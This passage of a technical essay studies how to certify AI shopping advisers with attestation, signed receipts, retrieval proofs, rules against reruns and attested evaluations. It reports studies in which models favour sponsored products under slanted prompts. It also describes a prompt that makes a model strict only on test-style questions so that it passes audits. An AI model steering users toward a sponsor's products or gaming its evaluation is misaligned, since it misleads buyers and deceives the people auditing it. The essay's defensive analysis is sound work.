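She buys at 0.5 or above, so she should buy in the first case and refuse in the second. The model, its answer and the attestation are the same in both.

| Per 1,000 products | Good ones recommended | Bad ones recommended | Chance that a recommended product is good |
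|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads three at random, recommends if all are favourable | 103 | 19 | 84% |
| Model reads three the shop picked, recommends if all are favourable | 300 | 432 | 41% |
| Model reads all ten, recommends if at least six are favourable | 255 | 33 | 88% |

A buyer who mistakes selected documents for a random sample buys 432 bad cleaners for every 300 good ones. If she knows they were selected, she buys nothing, so shops with good products also lose their sales.

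She also needs to know how many documents the shop could choose from, which a hash of the three documents doesn't reveal. With 20 instead of ten, nearly every bad product has three favourable documents, and a recommendation raises her estimate only from 0.30 to 0.31. A certifier could make picking harder by requiring the model to read more documents. If the model must find five favourable documents and the shop has ten to pick from, a recommendation raises her estimate to 0.73, because only 15% of bad products have that many.

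### How far chosen context shifts real models

Experiments suggest that most models only partly detect and correct for slant in their instructions or documents.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged but didn't require them to favour certain airlines. The user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, so the same system prompt can produce different advice for different users.

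*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open models, some of them released in 2026. The average was 46.9%, but individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. A certificate that names the model therefore has some value even if the prompt is secret, provided the certifier has tested the model with slanted prompts. In another test, the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was short of money. The open models promoted a lender in 96% of trials, and two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

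*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the document experiment closest to the vacuum cleaner example. The researchers took 210 contested questions on 42 topics and made two versions of a document collection, one with extra documents in favour and one with extra documents against. Human reviewers checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources. The researchers scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's average scores when the added documents made up about 19% of the debate material on each topic.

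| What the model read | Extra documents in favour | Extra documents against |
|---|---|---|
| The top five search results | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| The same five, with a warning that they may be one-sided | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Two documents for, two against, one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| The balanced five, with the warning | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Four models from other developers shifted in the same directions. Even when the added documents made up only 6% of the debate material, Claude's averages were +0.12 and −0.13. The warning alone did little, presumably because the model can't supply arguments it hasn't been given. A certified prompt that tells the model to be sceptical is therefore a weak safeguard. Balancing works much better, but only if the collection contains the opposing documents, which a shop could have removed.

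Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models between three and seven one-sentence arguments on each of 30 contested questions. The share of answers that switched to the argued side ranged from 0% to 63%, depending on the model and the wording, and most answers that started out neutral or opposed stayed that way. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) slanted the searches behind a fact-checking system. About half of the retrieved documents changed, but the verdicts changed only modestly. Claims with a definite answer may be harder to shift than contested ones. If so, a shop could more easily slant the answer to "Is this cleaner any good?" than the answer to "How much does it weigh?".

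The shop can also gain from choosing the number and order of the documents it supplies. An older study, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), found that models tended to favor the view that more documents supported, and that document order affected their answers.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Some systems leave the prompt unmeasured on purpose. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, present a design that is meant to let developers prove that an answer passed a public safety filter, or guardrail, without revealing the agent behind it (the model together with its prompts and tools).

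1. A public program that contains the filter starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it.
2. The developer loads the agent into the program as a secret input, which the hardware doesn't measure.
3. The program runs the filter on the agent's inputs and outputs, and on its tool calls where necessary.
4. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the question and the answer.

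The team built this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The buyer's check caught every change they made to the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer. Running inside the TEE made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and signing added a tenth of a second. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary machine that could run the same agent.

Jin and colleagues warn that a proof of guardrail is not a proof of safety. Of the two filters tested, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and Loki, a fact checker, caught 81% of false claims but also rejected 39% of true ones. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can test against it until a bad answer gets through. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also bypass the filter, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the secret part to text that can't execute,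 such as prompts.

The shop could bias the report through the prompt alone, by telling the agent to mention only a cleaner's strengths. The fact checker would not reject the report, because nothing in it would be false. The prototype also gets its text from GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the model runs outside the TEE and the buyer has to decide whether to trust that service.

### AEX and signed records of rewriting

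*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a simpler kind of evidence that links an answer to the question. The AI service signs hashes of the request it received and the answer it returned, and the buyer's software checks both. This catches anyone who alters the answer in transit or reuses a signature from another conversation. In a local prototype, verification took about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

AEX doesn't require a trusted execution environment, so anyone relying on its signature has to trust the service that signed. Guan states that AEX can't rule out hidden prompts, private retrieval or server-side policy text, and that it doesn't identify the model's weights.

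It can, however, record changes that the parties choose to declare. Suppose the shop's server adds a system prompt to the buyer's question, and a second server adds product reviews:

question → question + prompt → question + prompt + reviews

Each server signs a receipt containing hashes of the request before and after its change, and a label for the policy it applied. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the buyer's question to the request that the model is supposed to have received. The buyer can then see which servers changed her question and in what order. In a later dispute, an auditor can demand the text and check it against the hashes.

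The receipts don't show whether a change was reasonable. The service that signs last could also misreport the request it ran, unless a TEE does the signing. Guan suggests combining receipts with TEE signing.

The shop gives up little secrecy. The receipts reveal which companies handle its requests and the names of its policies, but not the prompt. The buyer risks more, because a short question is easy to guess from its hash unless her software adds a random string to the request.

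### Publishing, hashing or auditing the prompt

The shop could publish its system prompt. Jin and Duan's team calls it unrealistic to require developers to expose their agents, because system prompts are proprietary knowledge. But keeping prompts secret may protect developers less than they think. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) advises them not to assume that any part of a system prompt will stay private. It also advises them not to rely on a prompt to control the model's behaviour, because a determined user can steer the model away from it. The buyer could read a published prompt to see what the shop asked for, but someone would still have to test what the model does with it.

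A shop that wants to keep its prompt secret could show it to a certifier, who tests it with the model and signs its hash. This still reveals the prompt to one outsider, and the shop needs a new review every time it changes a word. The certifier has to review the prompt carefully, because a single prompt can treat products differently. For example, a prompt that says "If the return rate is above 10%, talk about the suction" has the same hash whether the vacuum cleaner is good or bad.

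The certifier could also be a machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how a language model inside a TEE could read secret code, score it and tie the score to the code's hash. The same method should work for a secret prompt without revealing it to outsiders. The shop might still word the prompt to fool the auditing model, and if it can retry in private, it can keep rewording the prompt until one version passes.

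With a mathematical proof, the shop can show that it used a particular prompt without revealing it. In *FlashProve-Next*, the provider commits to its hidden prompts along with the weights, and each proof shows that the answer came from both. If the provider later switches to another prompt, it can't produce a valid proof. Proving is slow. It took 450 seconds of GPU time in a test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

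The default settings also allow the provider to replace just under half of an answer's tokens without failing the check. This tolerance is reasonable for catching a provider that uses a cheaper model, but dangerous with a shop, which might need to change only one word, from "avoid" to "buy". Lowering the limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation for proving, and the shop could still change a word.

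### Certified collections and proofs of retrieval

A shop could also prove that it didn't drop the complaints from the search results. AI services usually search by meaning. They turn the question and each document into lists of numbers, then return the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's.

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search service that publishes a cryptographic commitment to each version of its collection. If a client challenges a result, the service proves that the published search procedure, run on the committed version, returns exactly the list the client received. The paper's examples of cheating include hiding unfavourable items about a sponsor and answering from an old version that lacks recent updates.

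*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) does the same for the graph-based search that large services commonly use. A proof takes 0.8 seconds for a collection of one million items and 2.0 seconds for 100 million. For the smaller collection, the client checks the proof in 40 milliseconds. Proving a search this way takes far less computation than proving the run of a large model.

Suppose the shop commits to all ten documents in the earlier example, and the search picks the three most relevant, whether or not they are favourable. Three favourable documents should then raise the buyer's estimate to about 0.84, as a random draw would. But if the shop removes the complaints before it commits, the proof is just as valid, and her estimate should stay near 0.41.

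Neither system prevents this. Avramov and colleagues guarantee a correct search of the committed index, the structure that links similar items. They don't check how the provider built the index, though they note that other techniques could. A badly built index could leave a complaint in the collection but make it almost impossible to find. Qiu and colleagues leave others to decide which version of a collection is the authorised one, and mention transparency logs as one option.

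Someone other than the shop, such as a consumer organisation that gathers every review it can find, therefore has to vouch for the collection. *TrustRAG* (2026) proposes a system that scores documents for credibility, answers only from those whose origin it has verified, and attaches a certificate that any client can replay.

Both retrieval proofs keep the collection hidden, which matters if it contains paywalled reviews or customers' records. But an outside certifier would have to see the collection, including return rates the shop might not want to share. Like proofs about models, these proofs don't hide the buyer's question from the service.

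### Proofs of where a web page came from

The shop might instead claim that a review came from a well-known testing site. A recording of the shop's TLS connection to the site wouldn't prove this to the buyer, because both ends share the same keys, so the shop could have forged the site's messages.

One solution is for the attested program to open the connection and check the site's certificate, as the program in Proof-of-Guardrail can do when it calls outside services. Another solution is to divide the connection's keys between the shop and an independent notary, as in the TLSNotary protocol. The shop then can't forge the site's messages alone, and the notary never sees the page, but the buyer has to trust that the two aren't colluding.

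Proofs of origin are useful because nobody can recompute the contents of a web page. *VET Your Agent* (2025) notes that it is difficult to check an agent by rerunning it when its sources change quickly, as price feeds do. A second run may get a different price even if nobody tampered with the first.

Proving where sources came from doesn't stop a shop from using only the favourable ones. A shop that searches ten sites and finds favourable reviews on three can prove where those reviews came from without mentioning the other seven sites. Privacy protections can make this worse. A shop should be able to hide a customer's name and address on a page, but the same ability may let it hide a paragraph about a broken motor. The buyer's software would need rules about which parts the shop may hide.

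### Questions sent straight from the buyer

The buyer could avoid most of these problems by not using the shop's adviser. Her browser could send the question to a certified model with a published prompt, and the model could search for reviews itself. The shop would then no longer write the instructions or choose the sources, although its own product pages might still appear in the search results. She would have to pay for the model, and she would lose information that only the shop has, such as its return rates. The model's provider would also see her question unless it ran the model in a TEE.

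Asking the shop's adviser for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation may also help. When Maier and colleagues added this request, about thirty tokens long, in the flight experiment, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models and from 53.0% to zero across the two from OpenAI.

The conditions were favourable because the model could see both flights and their prices, and its prompt only encouraged it to favour the sponsors. A table can't include a complaint that the shop left out, and a stricter prompt might forbid tables. The shop could delete the request before it reached the model, and the buyer would notice only if the signature also covered the input.

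## Running the certified pipeline many times and showing one result

Even if a certifier fixes the prompt, the documents and the question, and the hardware signs every answer, the random seed can change from run to run. Asking the same question again may therefore produce a different answer that also has a valid attestation. The shop can run the adviser in private until it recommends the cleaner, then show the buyer that run and delete the rest.

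### Five tries at a recommendation

The certified policy in the running example recommends every good product, and each bad one with probability 3/7. If the runs are independent, n runs on a bad product produce at least one recommendation with probability

1 − (4/7)ⁿ

For five runs this is about 0.94, so a recommendation should leave the buyer at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.94) ≈ 0.31

| Runs the shop can make | Bad products that get a recommendation | Chance that a recommended product is good | Bad products bought per 1,000 by a buyer who doesn't know of the retries |
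|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 50% | 300 |
| 2 | 67% | 39% | 471 |
| 5 | 94% | 31% | 657 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 30% | 697 |

A buyer who knows that the shop can make even two runs should stop buying, and the shop then sells nothing. The same happens to a shop that runs the adviser only once but can't prove it. A shop that keeps retrying needs only 7/3 runs on average to get a recommendation for a bad product.

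The table assumes that all the randomness comes from the seed. If the adviser always recommends the same 3/7 of bad products because of the content of those products' documents, the shop gains nothing by rerunning it.

### What hidden runs do to commitment

Dai and colleagues study a sender who can hide some of its experiments but not the first. The sender publicly chooses an experiment, and the receiver sees the result. The sender then learns how many more experiments it can run, runs them in private, and shows only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many the sender could run.

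A public first run is enough for a buyer who only decides whether to buy. If it recommends the cleaner, she buys, and the shop has no reason to run the pipeline again. If it doesn't, she knows the cleaner is bad, because the policy recommends every good one, so no later recommendation should change her mind. The shop sells 60% of its products, as it would with full commitment.

Hidden runs can still do harm when the receiver has more than two choices. In the three-action example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver picks 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals that number. A manager might, for instance, buy no cleaners if she thinks the chance that the product is good is below 1/3, two if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three if it is above 2/3. If she puts the chance at 1/2, she buys two. The shop can secretly run a test that reveals whether the product is good, then show a good result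 to sell three or hide a bad one and still sell two.

Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if, in some state that the belief allows, the sender would do better by proving that state. Here, every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 products are good. With full commitment, the shop's best rule recommends all 300 and 600 of the bad ones. The manager then believes that each recommended product has exactly a 1/3 chance of being good, and the shop sells 1,800 cleaners, compared with 900 under full disclosure. Now suppose the shop can run one hidden test on half of all products. If it uses these tests to prove that good products are good, 150 of them no longer rely on the recommendation alone. Only 20% of the remaining 750 recommended products are good, so the manager buys none of those. The shop could adjust its rule, but Dai and colleagues prove that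 it can't sell the full 1,800 in any equilibrium.

Their general results depend on what the receiver knows about the sender's capacity:

- If she knows exactly how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. It can use up its spare tests on experiments that reveal nothing and show all the results, which proves that it has hidden none.
- If she is almost certain of the number, some equilibrium comes close to the commitment payoff.
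- If she thinks many different numbers are plausible, and the sender's best rule leads to a non-credible belief, the sender can fall short in every equilibrium.

The proof of the last result compares senders with different capacities. A sender with one extra test can copy a sender without it, then use the extra test to prove the good state whenever that helps. Each extra test must therefore raise the sender's payoff. If the sender came close to its commitment payoff on average, these gains would add up to more than any sender can earn.

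### Stricter policies and costly runs

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart assume that even the first experiment is private. They show that the sender can still get the payoff it would get with commitment if it always has at least one try and the receiver has a response, such as refusing to buy, that is bad enough to deter deviations. The sender compensates for the retries by using a stricter test.

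For example, if everyone knows that the shop makes up to five runs, the policy should recommend a bad product only 10.6% of the time per run, because

1 − (1 − 0.106)⁵ ≈ 3/7

The buyer doesn't need to know exactly how many runs the shop can make. Suppose the shop can always make one run, and after each run has a 4/5 chance of being able to make another, so it can make five on average. A rate of 3/23, or 13%, then has the same effect. Taken at face value, a recommendation from this policy would make the buyer 77% confident. Because the shop may have retried, she lowers that to 50%, and buys.

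The two papers make different assumptions about surprises, which is why this seems to contradict the result about the manager. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the manager may buy no cleaners when the shop unexpectedly proves that one is good, which deters the shop from showing the proof. Dai and colleagues require her to believe the proof, which seems more realistic when her software can check it. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, they need the same credibility condition for a sender who, like the shop, wants the same thing in every state.

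*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a sender who can run as many tests as it likes but pays for each one. A favourable result is informative only because senders sometimes give up, and they do so more often when the state is bad. The table follows one of the paper's examples, in which half of the products are good, each test is right 7/8 of the time, and one favourable result is enough to make the sale.

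| Value of a sale divided by the cost of a test | When the sender gives up | Chance that the product is good after one favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4.6 | After one failure | 88% |
| 4.6 to 7.1 | After two failures | 81% |
| 8 or more | Never | 50% |

An AI adviser would be far beyond the last row. If a sale earns the shop $20 and a run costs one cent, the ratio is 2,000, and a single favourable run tells the buyer nothing. She could ask for more of them. For the shop ever to give up, she must ask for more than

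(1 − 7/8) × 2,000 = 250

favourable results. At 250, a bad product would need about 2,000 runs, which cost the whole $20, while a good one would need about 286, or $2.86. A seller with $200 at stake would have to show over 2,500. If the receiver can look at only a limited number of results, a sender with enough at stake can't persuade her at all, and if tests are free, no number is enough.

These calculations assume that each test provides new evidence about the product. Hundreds of runs over the same documents would mostly measure how the adviser responds to those documents.

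Hidden testing can even help the receiver when tests are costly. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the sender design each test after seeing earlier results. They find that the sender persuades the receiver less often than with public tests, but the receiver gets better information.

### Counters and nonces

The attested program could count its runs for each product and sign the count with the answer. In the running example, a recommendation on the second run would prove that the cleaner is bad, since a good one would have been recommended on the first. With a less accurate pipeline that recommends 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones, one failure and one recommendation cancel out, and the buyer's estimate returns to 30%.

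A counter exposes retries on one machine, but the shop can still hide them by using a second machine with its own counter, or by changing a word in the question so that the program treats it as new. The shop may also be able to restore a saved copy of the machine with the old count, unless the program keeps its count with an outside service.

A nonce from the buyer stops the shop from stockpiling favourable answers before she asks, but doesn't by itself stop it from running the adviser ten times while she waits. *FlashProve-Next* uses client nonces to block replayed answers, but explicitly doesn't protect against a provider that keeps changing its own nonce to influence the result.

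Solberg ties the buyer's nonce to the seed in Sable:

seed = Hash(nonce, weights commitment, prompt, settings)

With the nonce and the other inputs fixed, only one answer can pass the check. But the shop can sample a new answer by changing any input it controls, even if it only adds a space to the system prompt or raises the maximum answer length from 500 tokens to 501. The buyer's software therefore has to reject any answer unless the prompt and the maximum length both match their published values.

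The shop could also report a server error whenever it dislikes the answer, and wait for the buyer to try again with a new nonce. Five such attempts would result in the same 94% as in the first table. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send a nonce only after the server has committed to answering. The buyer's browser could also resend the old nonce, which gives the shop no new answer to choose from if the rest of the input stays the same.

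Another remedy is for the program to encrypt its reply so that only the buyer can read it. The shop then can't discard replies based on their content. The length of a reply may still reveal something about its content, because a warning is often longer than an endorsement.

### Seeds the shop can't choose

A recommendation on a product page has to be ready before any buyer arrives with a nonce. The shop could instead derive one seed per product from a secret key and publish a cryptographic commitment to that key. This prevents it from redrawing the seed for a single product later, but not from trying many keys first. With ten bad products, a random key produces recommendations for all ten with probability

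(3/7)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 4,800

The shop can drop a key at the first failure, so finding a suitable key takes about 8,400 runs on average, or $84 at one cent per run.

A verifiable random function has a similar weakness. It lets the holder of a secret key prove that it computed a random-looking number correctly. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) points out that the function's guarantee depends on the key holder not colluding with whoever chooses the input, but here the shop might both hold the key and choose the input.

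The paper's protocol gets its randomness from measurements on a quantum computer. The hash of the latest block in a blockchain determines which circuits the computer must run, so the provider can't predict them and anyone can recompute them afterwards. A simpler scheme could derive the shop's seed directly from a block's hash, which would remove the choice of key, but the shop could still choose which block to use, or enter many versions of a question and keep the one that does best. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which uses public randomness to pick the parts of a model's computation to prove, warns about both tactics and leaves it to an outside party to enforce a single registration.

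*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that reruns often differ even with a fixed seed. Unless the certified software makes every rerun identical, the shop could rerun the same question under different server loads and show only one of the results.

### Registering the question and counting the runs

A public register could stop the shop from choosing among seeds. The shop would have to enter the product, question and pipeline before the random value exists. Each entry would then get one seed, and an entry without a published answer would look suspicious. The shop could still try 20 wordings of the question in private and register only the one that produces the most recommendations. A standard question for all products would prevent this.

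Registration also needs enforcement. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials that were legally required to report results within a year, which found that only 40.9% met the deadline.

It can also encourage forgery. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) shows this with a model of a researcher who needs a positive result to publish. In one example, half of all claims are true and each test is right 80% of the time. Running a test subtracts 0.15 from the researcher's payoff and faking a result subtracts 0.75, while publishing adds 1 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false.

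Without registration, the researcher tests up to four times and then gives up. Registration allows only one test. After a negative result, the claim still has a 20% chance of being true, so faking a positive result is worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.75 = 0.01

and the researcher fakes it. The share of claims published and true, minus the share published and false, falls from 0.204 to zero. If faking cost slightly more, registration would instead raise this score to 0.3. Limits on retries are therefore most useful when attestations are hard to forge, which may not be the case if the shop owns the server.

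Publishing the number of runs allows retries but makes them visible. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose this for research, where a signed record of one experiment doesn't show how many others the researchers ran. Their tool, K-Veritas, reports each run to an outside service when the run ends, even if it failed or was interrupted. Interrupted runs matter because a shop could stop the adviser as soon as an answer began badly.

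If a shop tries each of 1,000 products up to five times, stopping once the product is recommended, the total will be about 1,834 runs. Buyers can tell from a count that high that something is wrong, but not which products the shop retried, so they also need a count for each product. Some reruns will have innocent causes, such as a crash or a new batch of reviews.

Keita and Homan concede that runs outside their tool stay hidden. In the case of the AI adviser, the shop can't show such runs to a buyer because they carry no valid signature, but it can use them to learn which products and wordings are worth an official run.

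## From proof of one run to commitment to a reporting policy

Limits on reruns and on chosen inputs make a single attested answer more informative. Bayesian persuasion also assumes that the sender follows one rule for every product and that the receiver knows the rule. Attestation gives the shop this kind of commitment only if the shop fixes its policy before it knows whether the product is good, every report comes from that policy, the shop can't secretly replace it, and the buyer knows how the policy's reports depend on the product's quality.

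### What goes wrong without each condition

Timing matters even if every certificate is accurate. Suppose a certifier has approved two versions of the adviser. Each recommends all good products and 3/7 of the bad ones, but they recommend different bad ones. A shop that looks at the product first and then picks the version can get a recommendation for 6/7 of its bad products, so a recommendation should leave the buyer at

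0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 6/7) ≈ 0.33

and she shouldn't buy. A policy that the shop fixes in January comes in time for a cleaner that arrives in March, but not for one already in the warehouse. Kamenica and Lin cite two papers on when a sender who already knows the state can still earn as much as a committed one, so the condition isn't always necessary. But the buyer would then have to work out what the shop's choice of policy reveals.

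The shop can still write recommendations by hand, so the buyer's software must ignore any without a valid signature to ensure that every report it uses comes from the policy.

Replacing the policy changes a hash if the attestation covers the part that changed. The buyer's software can detect the change only if it has the expected hash to compare against. If it accepts anything that carries the certifier's name, the shop can switch to a laxer approved version without the buyer knowing.

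Knowing how the reports depend on quality is the hardest condition to meet. Someone has to try the adviser on products already known to be good or bad and count how often it recommends each kind, because neither the model's weights nor a hash of them shows whether it recommends 3% of bad products or 90%.

### Signed test results

The shop could do the counting itself, but it has an interest in the result. In an attested evaluation, a program inside a TEE loads the model and the test cases, runs the test and signs the score:

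result = Sign(TEE's key; Hash(weights), Hash(test cases), Hash(test code), score)

When the adviser later answers a customer, the TEE signs the hash of the weights along with the answer. If the two hashes match, the model that answered is the one that received the score.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built this for small classifiers on Intel's SGX. A short Python script computes the accuracy, and the hardware measures the script along with everything else. The verifier keeps a list of which scripts are approved for which properties, so a script approved for accuracy can't be used to attest fairness. Signing takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of model size, which is negligible in a test that lasts minutes. The system still needs a trusted certifier to vouch for the test data. Duddu and colleagues also point out that attestation guarantees that a computation took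 place, not that it was correct, so if the script miscounts, the TEE still signs the result.

A developer may not want to show its weights to an auditor, and the auditor may not want to show its test cases to a developer who could train on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) solve this by having both sides encrypt their files for the same TEE.

1. The TEE decrypts the model, the test code and the test cases, and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the result.
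2. It releases one overall score, and publishes a signed statement of that score in a transparency log.
3. To serve customers, another TEE fetches the statement from the log and loads the model. If the model's hash differs from the audited one, it refuses to run.
4. For each answer, it signs the model's hash, the question, the answer and the score.

The vacuum cleaner buyer would then receive the test result together with the recommendation.

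The design also lets a developer audit a compressed copy of a model and serve the original, with a signed statement that the TEE made the copy from the original. This is weaker evidence, because the two can behave differently. In the prototype, the compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, and the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on a GPU, though other settings account for part of the gap. A shop whose adviser is close to the 3/7 limit would need a test of the model it serves.

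Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended Laminator to language models by adding a GPU with its own TEE features. Their signed statement covers the model, its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test cases, the score and the GPU's attestation. They also had to deal with data sets too large for protected memory. The machine's owner controls the disk, and could swap a test case between the moment when the program hashes it and the moment when the model reads it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each case as the model reads it, together with its position in the list, and multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime:

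hash of the set = h(case 1, 1) × h(case 2, 2) × h(case 3, 3) × … (mod q)

The program can read the cases in any order because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, and including each case's position exposes an owner who swaps two of them. This takes about 2.3 milliseconds per case.

| System | Models tested | Hardware | Cost compared with the same test without attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
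| Laminator | Classifiers with up to 15 million parameters | Intel processor | At most 0.35% longer |
| Attestable Audits | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | Amazon Nitro, no GPU | 2.2 times the price |
| PAL\*M | Three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | Intel processor and Nvidia H100 | 0.1% to 2.5% longer with the cases in memory, 0.2% to 11% with the cases on disk |

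The price for Attestable Audits understates the difference because the prototype ran without a GPU, and language models run poorly that way. It produced 1.8 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an ordinary GPU produced 202 at $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with an attested GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as an unprotected one, and PAL\*M has since done much better.

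Attestation adds proportionally more time to a single answer than to a long session. Hashing Llama's weights took PAL\*M 27 seconds, almost twice as long as the whole job took without attestation. Over a session of 50 questions, attestation added 29 seconds to the 227 the session took without it. A shop would hash the weights once, when the adviser starts.

The statements must also refer to the same thing. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* gives the example of training data. Developers usually clean the data before training, so the hash in a statement about the raw data doesn't match the hash in the statement about training. Another signed statement has to connect them. The shop has a similar problem. All three systems tie the score to a model, but the 3/7 is the whole pipeline's score, and a new system prompt could raise it to 7/7.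 The test therefore has to run the shop's prompt and search software along with the model, and the signed result has to include their hashes.

### A test with 300 bad vacuum cleaners

Suppose the signed result reports that the adviser recommended all the good cleaners in the test and 129 of 300 bad ones, or 43%. The result is a sample, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The usual 95% interval is

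0.43 ± 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 300) ≈ 0.43 ± 0.056

or 37.4% to 48.6%. At the upper limit, a recommendation means that the product is good with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.486) ≈ 0.47

If the buyer's browser acts on the upper limit, it will advise her not to buy. The upper limit stays below 3/7 only if the adviser recommends at most 112 of the 300, or about 37%.

| Bad cleaners in the test | Highest rate that passes | Products sold per 1,000 | Good bought minus bad bought |
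|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.0% | 531 | 69 |
| 300 | 37.3% | 561 | 39 |
| 3,000 | 41.1% | 587 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 41.9% | 593 | 7 |
| Unlimited | 42.9% | 600 | 0 |

The sales figures assume that the true rate equals the measured one. A careful shop would aim for a true rate below 37%, because an adviser at 37% would fail the 300-case test about half the time. To pass 95% of the time, the adviser would need a true rate of about 33%.

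The buyer does better with the smaller tests only because her browser uses the upper limit instead of the best estimate. If she went by the best estimate, she would accept a measured rate just under 3/7 and on average gain almost nothing. If the browser maker announces the stricter rule in advance and sticks to it, the shop has to leave a margin, which benefits the buyer. The rule also gives the shop a reason to pay for larger tests.

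This hardly affects an honest shop. If its adviser recommends none of the 300 bad cleaners, the upper limit on how often it recommends a bad one is about 1%, and a buyer who gets a recommendation can be 98% confident that the cleaner is good.

The test must include good cleaners too. If the adviser recommends only 90% of the good ones, the buyer can tolerate the adviser recommending at most 0.9 × 3/7, or 38.6%, of the bad ones. The test doesn't measure what share of the shop's products are good, so the buyer needs another source for the 30% figure.

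The shop must also be unable to retake the test in private. An adviser with a true rate of 45% has roughly one chance in 200 of scoring 112 or lower on a 300-case test. PAL\*M ran an 8-billion-parameter model through a 57-subject exam in about eight minutes, so 200 attempts would be practical. As with reruns of the adviser, registering each test before it starts would expose the failed attempts.

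### When the test cases differ from the shop's products

The interval allows for luck in drawing the cases, but assumes that they come from the same population as the products on sale. Suppose half of the bad cleaners in the test have obvious faults, such as a motor that fails within a week, and the adviser recommends 10% of them. The other half have faults that take a year to appear, and since early reviews are good, the adviser recommends 64% of those. The measured rate is 37%, which passes. If 80% of the shop's own bad cleaners have slow faults, the rate in use is

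0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 64% ≈ 53%

and a recommendation is worth only 0.45. The shop doesn't have to tamper with anything to bring this about. It only has to learn which faults the adviser misses and stock more products that have them.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Schnabl and colleagues keep the test cases secret from the developer, so the developer can't train the model on them. But if test questions all follow one format and customers' questions don't, a system prompt could tell the model to be strict only with that format. Test cases copied from real customers' questions, including the documents the search software returned, would be harder to tell apart from ordinary use.

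Labels are another weak point, because somebody has to decide which cleaners are bad, and slow faults don't show for a year. The attested program could save its recommendations and compare them with return rates a year later. The resulting figure would cover the shop's real products rather than a laboratory's selection, but it would describe last year's adviser, and the shop would supply the return rates unless someone else collected them.

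### Approving a new version

A transparency log can connect test results to the version in use. Each entry would hold the hashes of one version of the pipeline and that version's signed score. The log's operator regularly publishes a short hash that covers all entries so far, and anyone who kept an earlier hash can check that no entries it covered have been changed or removed. The buyer's browser would accept an answer only if its pipeline hashes match an entry.

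It should also accept only the current entry. Otherwise, if the log holds ten approved versions, the shop can choose among ten advisers after seeing the product. Schnabl and colleagues' published protocol omits protection against replaying old statements, so a real service would need to add such a rule.

Commitment would be strongest if the shop could never change the adviser, but then nobody could fix faults in its software. An intruder got into NEAR AI's server through a flaw in the attested program, and the flaw would have stayed open if the program could not be changed. But if the shop can replace the adviser overnight, it can wait until it learns that a new delivery is bad and then switch to a more generous version.

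A notice period would deal with most changes. If cleaners sell within 60 days and a new version takes effect 90 days after its entry in the log, the shop can't write the new version with any particular cleaner in mind. Urgent repairs can't wait 90 days, so the shop could be allowed to withdraw a version immediately. It is unlikely to abuse this right because it sells nothing in the meantime. It could also be allowed to repair the serving code at once if the weights and the prompt stay the same.

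An attested rerun of the test could check that a repair leaves the recommendations unchanged. If a supposed repair alters the answer for 1% of products, the chance that none of 300 cases reveals it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

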